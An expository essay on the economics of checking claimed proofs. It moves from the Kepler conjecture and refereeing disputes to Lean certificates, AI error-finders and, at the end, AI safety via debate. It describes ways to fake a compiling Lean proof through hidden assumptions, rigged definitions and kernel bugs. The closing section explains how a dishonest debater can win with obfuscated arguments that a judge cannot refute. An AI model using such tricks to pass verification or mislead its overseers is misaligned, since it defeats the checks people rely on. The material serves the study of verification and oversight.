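Some proofs take far more than forty hours to check. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, with a 250-page manuscript and three gigabytes of computer code and data. Most journals use one to three referees, but according to *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro 2006), the *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve. They held seminars that ran for whole academic years. In July 2002 they reported that they had found no errors and were 99 percent certain that the proof was sound. But they had not checked every line of code, and the editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that they never would, because "they have run out of energy".

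Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the full proof came out nearly eight years after submission. If each of the 12 referees had spent only 100 hours a year on it for four years, the total would have been 4,800 hours, or 120 times the 40 hours in the model.

The *Annals* published the proof without complete certification. That was a sensible decision if 99 percent was an honest estimate, since another search of the same kind would have cost thousands of hours to remove a doubt of 1 percent. Hales wanted more, and led a project to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years. At 2,000 hours a year that is 40,000 hours. To justify this expense by the remaining doubt alone, accepting a false proof would have to cost at least four million hours. (Hales also had a broader reason, which was that he expected formal proofs to become important in mathematics.)

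Authors can do a lot to make a proof easier to check. MacPherson thought that a clearer manuscript might have let the referees reach a definite answer. Hales and Ferguson had submitted five papers that read like lab reports, with notation that varied from one to the next, and did not want to spend another year rewriting them. Doing so might have saved the twelve referees some time. The archive ECCC has a rule about readability, and Goldreich judged that the report he warned readers about in 2021 broke it because it was not "in readable form".

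Finding an error does not always end the dispute over a proof. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work, and the dispute made the research area "toxic" for a few years. When Szpiro wrote, Hsiang still stood by the proof.

Complexity theorists report similar experiences on a smaller scale. Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity in 2009 that debunking proofs was not worth the time of most people in the field, and that anyone who had debunked a few "and gotten into arguments with the authors" would agree. As a student he read such papers until he found the mistake or, more often, could no longer follow them. In a comment on Lipton and Regan's 2014 post, the complexity theorist Paul Beame said he had sometimes patiently explained to authors what they had missed, and about three quarters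 of them remained unconvinced, often for years. Another commenter had begun to get phone calls. Fortnow's habit of answering once makes sense, since a second answer may only bring another draft.

Goldreich refuses to check claims about famous problems partly because checking takes too much of experts' time. He says that having the few experts proofread all the false claims would be "a vast waste of scarce resources". His condition for making an exception also saves their time, because the author has to write the convincing explanation he asks for, and an expert can judge it quickly. In effect, he replaces a 40-hour search with a short check, and reads further only if p turns out to be much higher than it looked.

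Authors could also pay their readers. Lipton (2019) suggested that someone who claims to have proved P = NP might offer a fixed sum or a share of the million-dollar Clay prize to anyone who reads the proof and repairs it or makes it more readable, provided that it is correct. A sceptic would not find this very tempting, because if the proof has one chance in 2,000 of being correct, the expected value of a tenth of the prize is $50.

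A reward makes the search for an error much more attractive. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) describes Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon who believed he had squared the circle. He promised before a notary to give nearly three thousand gold coins to anyone who proved him wrong. The mathematician François Nicole did so in 1727, but Mathulon was not convinced, and a court had to make him pay.

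### What the two mistakes cost

A loss of 1,000 hours may seem far too low for dismissing a correct proof of P ≠ NP. But if such a proof were worth a million hours to the field and one reader's dismissal were enough to lose it, then dismissing even a proof with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being correct would have an expected loss of 500 hours, and experts would have to read nearly every claimed proof.

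A dismissed proof is seldom lost, because the text survives and somebody else can read it. Heegner published his proof in 1952 and died in 1965, before Stark vindicated it in the late 1960s.

V is therefore the expected loss from the delay that one reader's refusal might cause. Suppose that having the proof a year earlier is worth 50,000 hours, and that a particular refusal has a 2 percent chance of delaying it by a year. Then V is 1,000 hours. V is higher for a reader whose opinion everyone else follows, and lower when many people are reading the same manuscript. It is also lower when other solvers are likely to find a proof soon. If famous problems continued to be solved as fast as they were in 2026, somebody would probably find another proof within a year or so, although the first author might still lose the credit.

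Accepting a false proof can also do harm, as a recent case shows. In 2025 the Springer Nature journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search", whose abstract claims a result stronger than P ≠ NP. One of its authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. In *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, Allender (2025) reports that the complexity theorists he knew on the editorial board had not heard of the paper.

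An expert could have refuted the paper's main theorem without reading the proof. The theorem concerns problems in which one must choose values for many variables that satisfy certain conditions. With 100 variables and ten possible values for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The paper claims that no method does substantially better than trying them all, even if each condition involves only two variables. But more than twenty years earlier, Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for that case that needs only about 10⁸⁰ steps.

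Allender and Williams wrote a comment that gave this counterexample and identified an error in the proof, which assumes that every algorithm must break the problem down in one particular way. The editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he saw no evidence of misconduct. The authors then replied that Williams's algorithm uses a lot of memory, and Allender had to explain to readers that the theorem does not concern memory. A short check before publication would have saved this work and protected the journal's reputation, which is part of F because readers rely on it when they decide what to accept unread.

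### What a wrong proof can teach

Lipton and Regan's main reason for reading doubtful proofs is that a failed one can lead to new mathematics. Their best example is Swart's failed proof, which prompted Yannakakis's theorem about symmetric linear programs. That theorem started the field of extended formulations, the study of how far extra variables can shorten the list of inequalities needed to describe a complicated shape. Lipton thinks that without Swart the field would have appeared many years later, if at all.

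Reading all 116 entries on Woeginger's list, at 40 hours each, would take 4,640 hours, or less than two and a half working years. If that reading led to a new field of mathematics, it could easily be worth the time, even if every proof on the list is wrong.

Attempts to square the circle have also had useful by-products. According to Jacob, Adriaan Metius is supposed to have found 355/113, an excellent approximation to π, while refuting one. Christiaan Huygens published a work on measuring the circle in response to another.

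In 1847, a mistake in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew attention to the right question, which was whether certain complex numbers break down into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. The theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. On March 1 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved it. He used complex numbers to split xⁿ + yⁿ into n factors, and assumed that the numbers he was using had unique prime factorizations. Joseph Liouville objected at the same meeting that Lamé had not proved this. Two weeks later Wantzel, who had settled the trisection problem ten years before, claimed to have filled the gap.

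Nobody could fill it, because the assumption is false in general. In the simpler system of numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down any further. In May Liouville read out a letter from Ernst Kummer, who had shown three years earlier that unique factorization fails for some of the numbers Lamé needed. Kummer had since invented "ideal" numbers that restore a form of it, and he used them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for a large class of exponents.

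Kummer's theory already existed, but the mathematicians in Paris learned from Lamé's mistake that unique factorization was the obstacle. Finding the objection also took very little effort, since Liouville raised it when he heard the argument.

Lipton was less hopeful by 2021. He wrote that the claims he saw always tried to settle the whole question without proving anything smaller on the way, so "the reader learns little". He pointed out that even a proof that finding cliques takes slightly more than linear time would be a major result. Gasarch commented that as a student he had expected wrong proofs to contain interesting ideas, but that none had except Swart's. One case in 116 is weak evidence that the rest are worth reading. Yannakakis's theorem was about Swart's whole method, so it does not show that a long search for the faulty line would have been worthwhile.

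Lipton and Regan ask for a short explanation of the new idea and how it gets past the known barriers, rather than proposing to read everything. An author who claims that P = NP should state the algorithm and estimate its running time, and any author should be able to derive some weaker results in neighbouring areas. This is close to Goldreich's policy in practice, since all three would read a manuscript that begins with a convincing new idea but would not search a hundred pages for one. Goldreich differs from Lipton and Regan mainly in how often he expects to find such an idea.

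### Leaving the reading to others

If one expert checks a proof carefully, the others don't have to, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Suppose every expert in a field would be willing to spend up to 100 hours to get a reliable verdict on a proof, and any one of them could produce it in 40. Each would check the proof if nobody else were going to, but would prefer that a colleague did.

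Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. An expert who reads the proof gains 100 − 40 = 60 hours. One who does not read it gains 100 hours if at least one of the others does. Let there be n experts, each of whom stays out with probability q. The chance that all the others stay out is qⁿ⁻¹, so reading and waiting are equally attractive when

100(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) = 60, or qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.4.

The chance that nobody reads the proof is qⁿ, which is 0.4 raised to the power n/(n − 1). This is 16 percent for two experts, 36 percent for ten, and nearly 40 percent for a hundred. If experts behave like this, a larger field is more likely to leave a proof unread, even though the benefit of reading it is also larger.

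If an expert finds an error and tells only the author, the next person who receives the manuscript has to search for it again. Lists like Woeginger's and public comments like Allender and Williams's prevent some of this repeated work.

Journals appoint referees to check submitted proofs, but researchers can decline to referee. When Allender edited *ACM Transactions on Computation Theory*, he sometimes had trouble finding referees for papers on P versus NP, and he often reviewed the papers himself.

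Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and several leading complexity theorists were soon discussing Deolalikar's August 2010 manuscript on Lipton's blog. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson thanked them and said he saw little point in cancelling his travel plans to duplicate their work. He was right to leave it to them, since they were already reading the manuscript. But he also warned that such an effort would not scale if claims of this quality arrived several times a year.

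### The Paris Academy stops reading

For more than ten years, the astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat volunteered to write nearly all the Paris Academy of Sciences' reports on squarings of the circle, claimed constructions of a square with exactly the area of a given circle. In 1775 he took over an astronomical yearbook and had much less time for these reports. Jacob thinks his willingness to do this work helps explain why the Academy had not banned the subject earlier.

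On May 3 of that year, after receiving a paper from La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, the Academy voted to stop accepting or examining papers on the subject. La Frainaye gave π as 256/81, and his calculations assumed that the square root of a number is one eighth of that number, which is true of 64. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the subject since 1686.

The Academy published four main reasons. It cited proofs by James Gregory and Isaac Newton that no general method squares every sector of a circle, which suggested that squaring the whole circle was impossible too. More than seventy years of experience had convinced it that criticism was useless and did not discourage the authors. It also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. Finally, it said that obsession with the problem had ruined several families, so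 it had a humane duty to make a public declaration.

The appeal to Gregory and Newton is an argument that p is very low, but not a proof. Ferdinand Lindemann first proved the construction impossible in 1882, 107 years after the ban. The argument from experience is about what the Academy gained for the time it spent, and Jacob's history supports it. Between 1742 and 1745, Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten papers in which a monk named Ancelot made the same error. After that his reports became very short, and he wrote of one paper only that it was worthless. He later led the campaign for the ban. Other members, such as Étienne Bézout and Alexandre Pingré, kept explaining errors in detail because they hoped to educate the authors.

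The argument from humanity was weaker. Jacob identified about 150 people who submitted circle squarings to the Academy, and only about ten of them defended their work unreasonably. A rumour of a prize did circulate, but only about a tenth of the 150 asked for one. The ban did not end belief in the prize, since Pierre Lanous wrote to the Academy in 1785 to claim it.

The members had made up their minds long before. In 1701 the Academy's own journal remarked that if geometers had accepted the strongest likelihood instead of absolute proof, they would long ago have agreed that squaring the circle was impossible. Yet until 1775 the Academy kept examining papers that it expected to be wrong. This was generous to the authors, and some members saw it as a form of teaching, but it is hard to defend as a way to find a correct solution.

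### A $200,000 offer

Unlike the Academy's members, who risked nothing of their own if they were mistaken, Aaronson risked his own money when he dismissed Deolalikar's proof. According to MIT News' *3 questions*, Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, emailed his 103-page manuscript to other researchers on Friday, August 6, 2010. By Monday, Aaronson had promised in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't* to add $200,000 to the million-dollar Clay prize if Deolalikar received it for this proof. People called it a bet, but Deolalikar would owe nothing if the proof failed. Two days later Aaronson limited the offer to January 1, 2019, to make clear that he was betting against one claim and not against a person forever, and Deolalikar had not received the prize by that date.

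Aaronson had not studied the manuscript in detail, and he said so. He was on holiday, his inbox was filling with requests for an opinion, and he wanted to state his hunch in a way that was fair to the author without doing the work needed to support it. One reader worked out what the offer implied. If it was worth about $100 to Aaronson to show how sure he was, he must have put the chance that the proof was right or fixable at no more than

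100/200,000 = 0.05%,

or one in 2,000. Aaronson replied that he would surely agree if he were a "Bayesian rationalist". He added that if somebody had really proved P ≠ NP, his life would change so much that the $200,000 would hardly matter.

A reader who privately dismisses a manuscript saves c, and if the proof was right, other people bear most of the loss. By promising $200,000, Aaronson took on part of that loss himself, which gave outsiders a reason to believe he meant what he said. Some colleagues were grateful because they could now answer emails by pointing to his post.

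Others objected to the offer. One colleague warned that it would draw attention to snap judgments instead of the technical evaluation of proofs, and several readers found it nasty or elitist. On August 12 Aaronson conceded that the critics were right. The offer had told people who trusted his motives something, but it had made those who thought him arrogant more certain of it. He later wrote that he should have given his reasons for doubt in the first place. That would have been cheaper than the offer and more helpful to readers, who could have checked the reasons for themselves.

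By August 10 Lipton and Regan had described four possible problems with the proof, and within days the experts agreed that it was fatally flawed. Deolalikar tended to answer each objection by promising to deal with it in the next draft, which Aaronson described to MIT News as "kind of a moving target". A year later, Lipton (2011) reported that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and said that referees were checking it, but would not make it public. As long as he kept it private, other experts could not examine it, however much effort they were willing to spend, and if they were wrong to dismiss it, nobody could go back to the text as Stark had gone back to Heegner's.

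## What changes when a computer can check the proof?

Unlike Deolalikar's private draft, a formal certificate lets anyone with a large enough computer check every step without understanding the argument or trusting the author.

A proof in Lean is an expression in a programming language, and a small program, the kernel, works out which statement the expression proves. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1, and it defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1. For example, to check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel applies these rules to 2 + 2 until it reaches 4, which matches the other side. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an author applies the function, the kernel checks that its input is a proof of A. Long proofs repeat a few such kinds of step millions of times.

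People and AI systems usually write in a shorthand that other parts of Lean expand into full expressions. Bugs in those parts do little harm, because the kernel checks the expanded expressions. Authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library that held nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions by October 2026, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

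A reader of a Lean proof can ignore the argument, but still has to trust the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the kernel. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard shows how a statement can go wrong. One file states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weak version may have an easy proof.

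Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs three: one treats equivalent statements as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns sorting objects into classes. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

A tool called Comparator automates much of the remaining work. Lean FRO, the non-profit organization behind Lean, dates it to June 2026. Someone other than the author writes a short challenge file containing only the statement to prove. Comparator runs the author's code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then checks that the theorem matches the challenge file and passes the data to one or more kernels. An author therefore cannot pass by proving a different theorem under the right name. A person still has to read the challenge file, because Comparator cannot check whether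 it states what mathematicians mean.

### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. It is zero at the negative even numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and its generalization, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note, without an ordinary paper. His attempt at a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it a "massive, unreadable travesty", according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Fukui adds that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

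The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, and Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It certifies four things:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
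3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a file with only the hypothesis in it, importing nothing but Mathlib, and two independent tools, one of them Comparator, matched it to Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several others written by different people in different programming languages. These checks used the exported data, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

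Vetting had caught a possible flaw in the formal statement. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and an early formulation did not exclude that point. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. As Fukui recounts, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes s = 1 anyway. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, sixteen months before anyone had a proof to submit.

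Other people repeated the checks on their own machines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels had accepted it by the following day.

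The Lean organizations were right to endorse the proof even though nobody had followed the argument. The detection probability explains why it can be rational to accept a proof without understanding it, just as it explains why it can be rational to reject one without finding the error. Suppose, for illustration, that the four checks together would let a wrong proof through once in 100,000 times. Even a claim that started with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right would then have a 98 percent chance after passing. Ten human readers who all miss the same subtle errors could not raise the probability nearly that much.

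An expert who received only the prose version could reasonably have set it aside, although the argument behind it was correct. At ten pages an hour, its 250,000 pages would take 25,000 hours to read, or more than twelve working years. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

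Alpöge's proof was only partly transferable in Easwaran's sense. Anyone could run the checks again, so readers didn't have to trust Alpöge and were protected from a careless or dishonest author. But no expert had become convinced by considering the proof's steps, so it didn't meet the part of Easwaran's standard that lets readers learn something.

### Asking the author for a certificate

Until recently, asking for a certificate would have amounted to rejecting the proof, because formalization took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in September 2026 Claude formalized the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Fukui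 had never written any Lean when he began to formalize his magic-square proof.

As certificates become affordable, their absence becomes evidence. Let a be the share of right proofs whose authors would supply one, and assume that nobody can supply one for a wrong proof. A missing certificate then multiplies the odds that a proof is right by

1 − a.

The probability a that a correct proof would come with a computer-checked certificate was close to zero in 2015, so a missing certificate was almost no evidence against a proof. If a is one half, a missing certificate halves the odds that the proof is correct. If a is 95 percent, it divides the odds by twenty, and a proof with a one in 2,000 chance of being correct drops to about one in 40,000.

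Asking for a formal proof takes a single sentence, and the author does the work. If a certificate arrives and its statement is already in Mathlib, checking it may take so little effort that even a very unlikely claim is worth examining. The author also learns from trying. Fukui used Lean to confirm that his theorem would follow from one further claim, so he knew exactly what was still missing.

A certificate could also settle disputes that refereeing has not. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. Mochizuki disagreed, and in 2021 his institute's journal published the papers after a committee that excluded him approved them. Fukui notes that most mathematicians still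 do not accept the proof and that nobody has formalized it.

The demand can be unfair, though. Some subjects lack the definitions needed even to state the result, so an author would first have to formalise those. Xena reports that in November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Even when a result can be stated in Lean, a good proof may not yet have been formalised. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from that journal, all stated in Lean. By October 2, entrants in a public competition had formally proved 40 of them, so a reader who demanded certificates that day would have rejected the other ten.

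Checking a long proof can also require expensive hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. An amateur with a file that size may find no one willing to run it. Fukui doubts that dozens of people would have given up their machines overnight for an unknown author's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal in its title but warns that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

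So a missing certificate should count heavily against an author who announces a solution to a famous problem that can already be stated in Mathlib, has had months to work on it, and already uses AI systems. It should count only a little against a geometer with a new paper, and not at all against anyone who wrote before about 2026.

### Files that compile and prove nothing

A wrong proof can come with a Lean file that compiles. The simplest way to produce one is to assume the conclusion. A theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" might say that if every relevant zero has real part 1/2, then every relevant zero has real part 1/2. The kernel will correctly accept this true statement. Because the assumption is part of the theorem, it doesn't appear in the list of axioms. Usually the assumption is better hidden, perhaps as a technical condition with an impressive name that is as strong as the conjecture.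 Fukui's file has the same form, but he says openly which claim remains unproved.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates such tricks with seven tiny files that all compile. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treats 1 as a prime number. Three of the fakes rely on rigged definitions. These three pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, and a reader can catch them only by checking how the file defines its terms.

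| What is wrong with the file | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| It adds the conclusion as an axiom or leaves a step unproved | The list of axioms |
| It assumes something as strong as the conclusion | Reading the statement, or comparing it with one that somebody else wrote |
| It gives a familiar word a new meaning | Reading the definitions, or the same comparison |
| It adds a theorem without sending it through the kernel | Running the kernel again on everything |
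| It exploits a bug in one kernel | Checking with other kernels |

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a more ingenious fake. The firm found that extracting one character from an extremely distant position in a text should give an empty result by Lean's definition, but the compiled program returned the entire text. This made an empty text equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The fake proof had to include an instruction to trust compiled code, which showed up as a fourth axiom.

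A Lean file can prove less than readers assume without anyone being dishonest. According to Xena, of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems.

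"It compiles in Lean" is thus weak evidence on its own. If a chatbot can produce a compiling file for half of all wrong proofs, a compiling file can at most double the odds that the proof is right. Most of a certificate's value comes from checking that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem.

### AI systems that look for errors

Most claimed proofs are still written in ordinary prose, and AI systems now search these for errors too. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores whether a system detects that a proof is wrong separately from whether it locates the error. A system gets full credit on a wrong proof only if it identifies the first incorrect step. If it calls the proof wrong without correctly identifying that step, it has made an undiagnosed rejection.

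Detection rates are high but come from few proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. A language model that read each proof whole caught 8 of the 10. A system that checked the steps one at a time, and traced the outside results they relied on, rejected all 10. The two invalid proofs that the first system missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking layout. Catching all 10 is encouraging, but a system with a true detection rate of only 74 percent would do so about one time in twenty.

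Locating errors is harder, especially in long papers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check every module separately. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, eight runs of the method found around 90 percent of the faulty steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight runs missed about 40 percent of the errors.

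Their smallest test is the most relevant to claimed proofs. It uses 16 AI-written answers to research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors, and a system gets credit only for explaining what is wrong. A single run of the new method found 66 percent of the errors, and 77 percent of the problems it reported were real. The model found 54 percent of the errors when asked directly. More runs raised the new method's share only to 71 percent, because repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same errors.

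A system that locates each error 66 percent of the time can detect that a proof is wrong more often than that. The 13 flawed answers averaged nearly two errors each. If a system finds each of two errors with probability 0.66, independently, it finds at least one 88 percent of the time. Knowing that the proof is wrong is enough for an expert deciding whether to read on, but an author who wants to repair it needs to know where the errors are.

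False alarms are hard to count, because published papers contain more errors than anybody has listed. In one test, *KAPPA* (2026), which combines AI agents with Lean to check statistics papers, recorded issues with eight of a paper's twelve results, although the answer key listed only one. Its developers checked the extra issues by hand and found none that affected the main result. A reader who rejected every paper with a flagged issue would reject many sound ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested models on 717 known issues in mathematics papers and found that GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, against 2 to 7 for the others. Its scoring had no penalty for extra reports, so a long list may come from careful reading or from flagging issues indiscriminately.

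### Three objections to machine-checked proofs

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". Their three objections concern the specification of what a machine has proved, the regress of checking the checker, and the usefulness of the result.

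Their example of a bad specification is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed the solids had no holes. A picture frame gives 0 instead of 2, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to find the right definition, and a machine could prove a theorem using a wrong definition.

The evidence supports this worry. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements that people had already formalized and reviewed. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 open problems and other statements in Lean, had needed 511 fixes for such mistakes by October. But human readers also overlooked the problem with the definition in Euler's formula, which had an ordinary proof. The same audits found that 7 of the 50 printed papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial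 one, without which the theorem was false. Formalization makes people write definitions down, where others can inspect them.

How much the objection matters depends on the statement. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines in Mathlib, and there are ways to test what they mean. By a theorem of Jeffrey Lagarias, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for every whole number n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

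Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

Fukui reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland used a formal version of this equivalence to connect Alpöge's result to a claim that does not mention zeros. The classification of finite simple groups is a worse case, because its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

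The regress objection is that a kernel is also software. DeMillo and Lipton point to soundness bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026, and report that Lean's kernel and another kernel, nanoda, both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Different kernels can therefore miss the same error, as human readers do. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) confirms a brief surge of such bugs, but says he had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to. He responded by writing a checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the programs that checked Alpöge's files.

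This does not end the regress, because something had to check the proof about con-leche, and set theory might be inconsistent. But nobody needs certainty to accept a proof. A false theorem would have to get past several programs by different authors, one of them proved correct, and that is far less likely than a few referees overlooking an error.

Two of DeMillo and Lipton's supporting points are mistaken. They say a reader has to trust the language model that produced the argument, but the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. They also cite the manuscripts OpenAI withdrew as evidence that the automated process is fragile. The three withdrawn for a sign error had no Lean code, so they show what can happen without a certificate.

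The last objection is "So what?", and it applies even if the machine's verdict is correct. DeMillo and Lipton value a proof for the ideas other people can take from it, but a machine-checked proof that nobody can read provides only one bit of information, verified or not verified. They would like AI companies to choose one interesting result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

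This objection is hard to answer as a complaint about what mathematics is for. Rubinstein's guide to Alpöge's argument was 265 pages long by November 22, and it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Three days after the endorsement, other mathematicians proposed a joint project to write a readable proof. Because of the certificate, they knew they would not be wasting the work on a false theorem, which readers of a new proof usually don't know when they begin. But the objection gives no reason to think that a certified proof is wrong. It can justify not reading 17 million lines, but someone who hasn't read them can still believe the theorem.

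## Should the judge of an AI debate reject an argument nobody can refute?

Lean can certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not the answers to most questions that people put to AI systems, such as "Should we interview this applicant?" Developers train these systems by rewarding good answers, so somebody has to judge them, and this gets harder as the answers draw on more knowledge that the judges lack. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to look for faults in the first one's answers.

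In their version of debate, two systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training makes each system better at beating the other.

Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this dispute and doesn't need a full list of the merits of both places.

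The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a billion. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one of them is also false. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge could never have counted some fifty million primes, but can check a few additions and test one number.

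Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and they argue until only one small inference is left for the judge to check. Because Alice called this the first mistake, she can't switch to another lemma if she loses the point. Under these rules, a critic has to identify a specific error to win.

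When one system can write out all its steps in advance, the debate can be even shorter. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which the other system points to one step and the judge checks only that step. But the other system still has to find the right step. The theory in the 2018 paper assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find it.

### Debates about physics

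In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials of debate about physics questions, with people in all the roles. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but couldn't work out the answer themselves. In each round the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and the debate continued on one of the disputed claims.

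The debater with the wrong answer could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It seemed possible to make one for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. At each early fork in these arguments, it was unclear which branch contained the mistake.

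The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from having solved the problem another way, but doesn't know which step fails. The debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. An opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess at random, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

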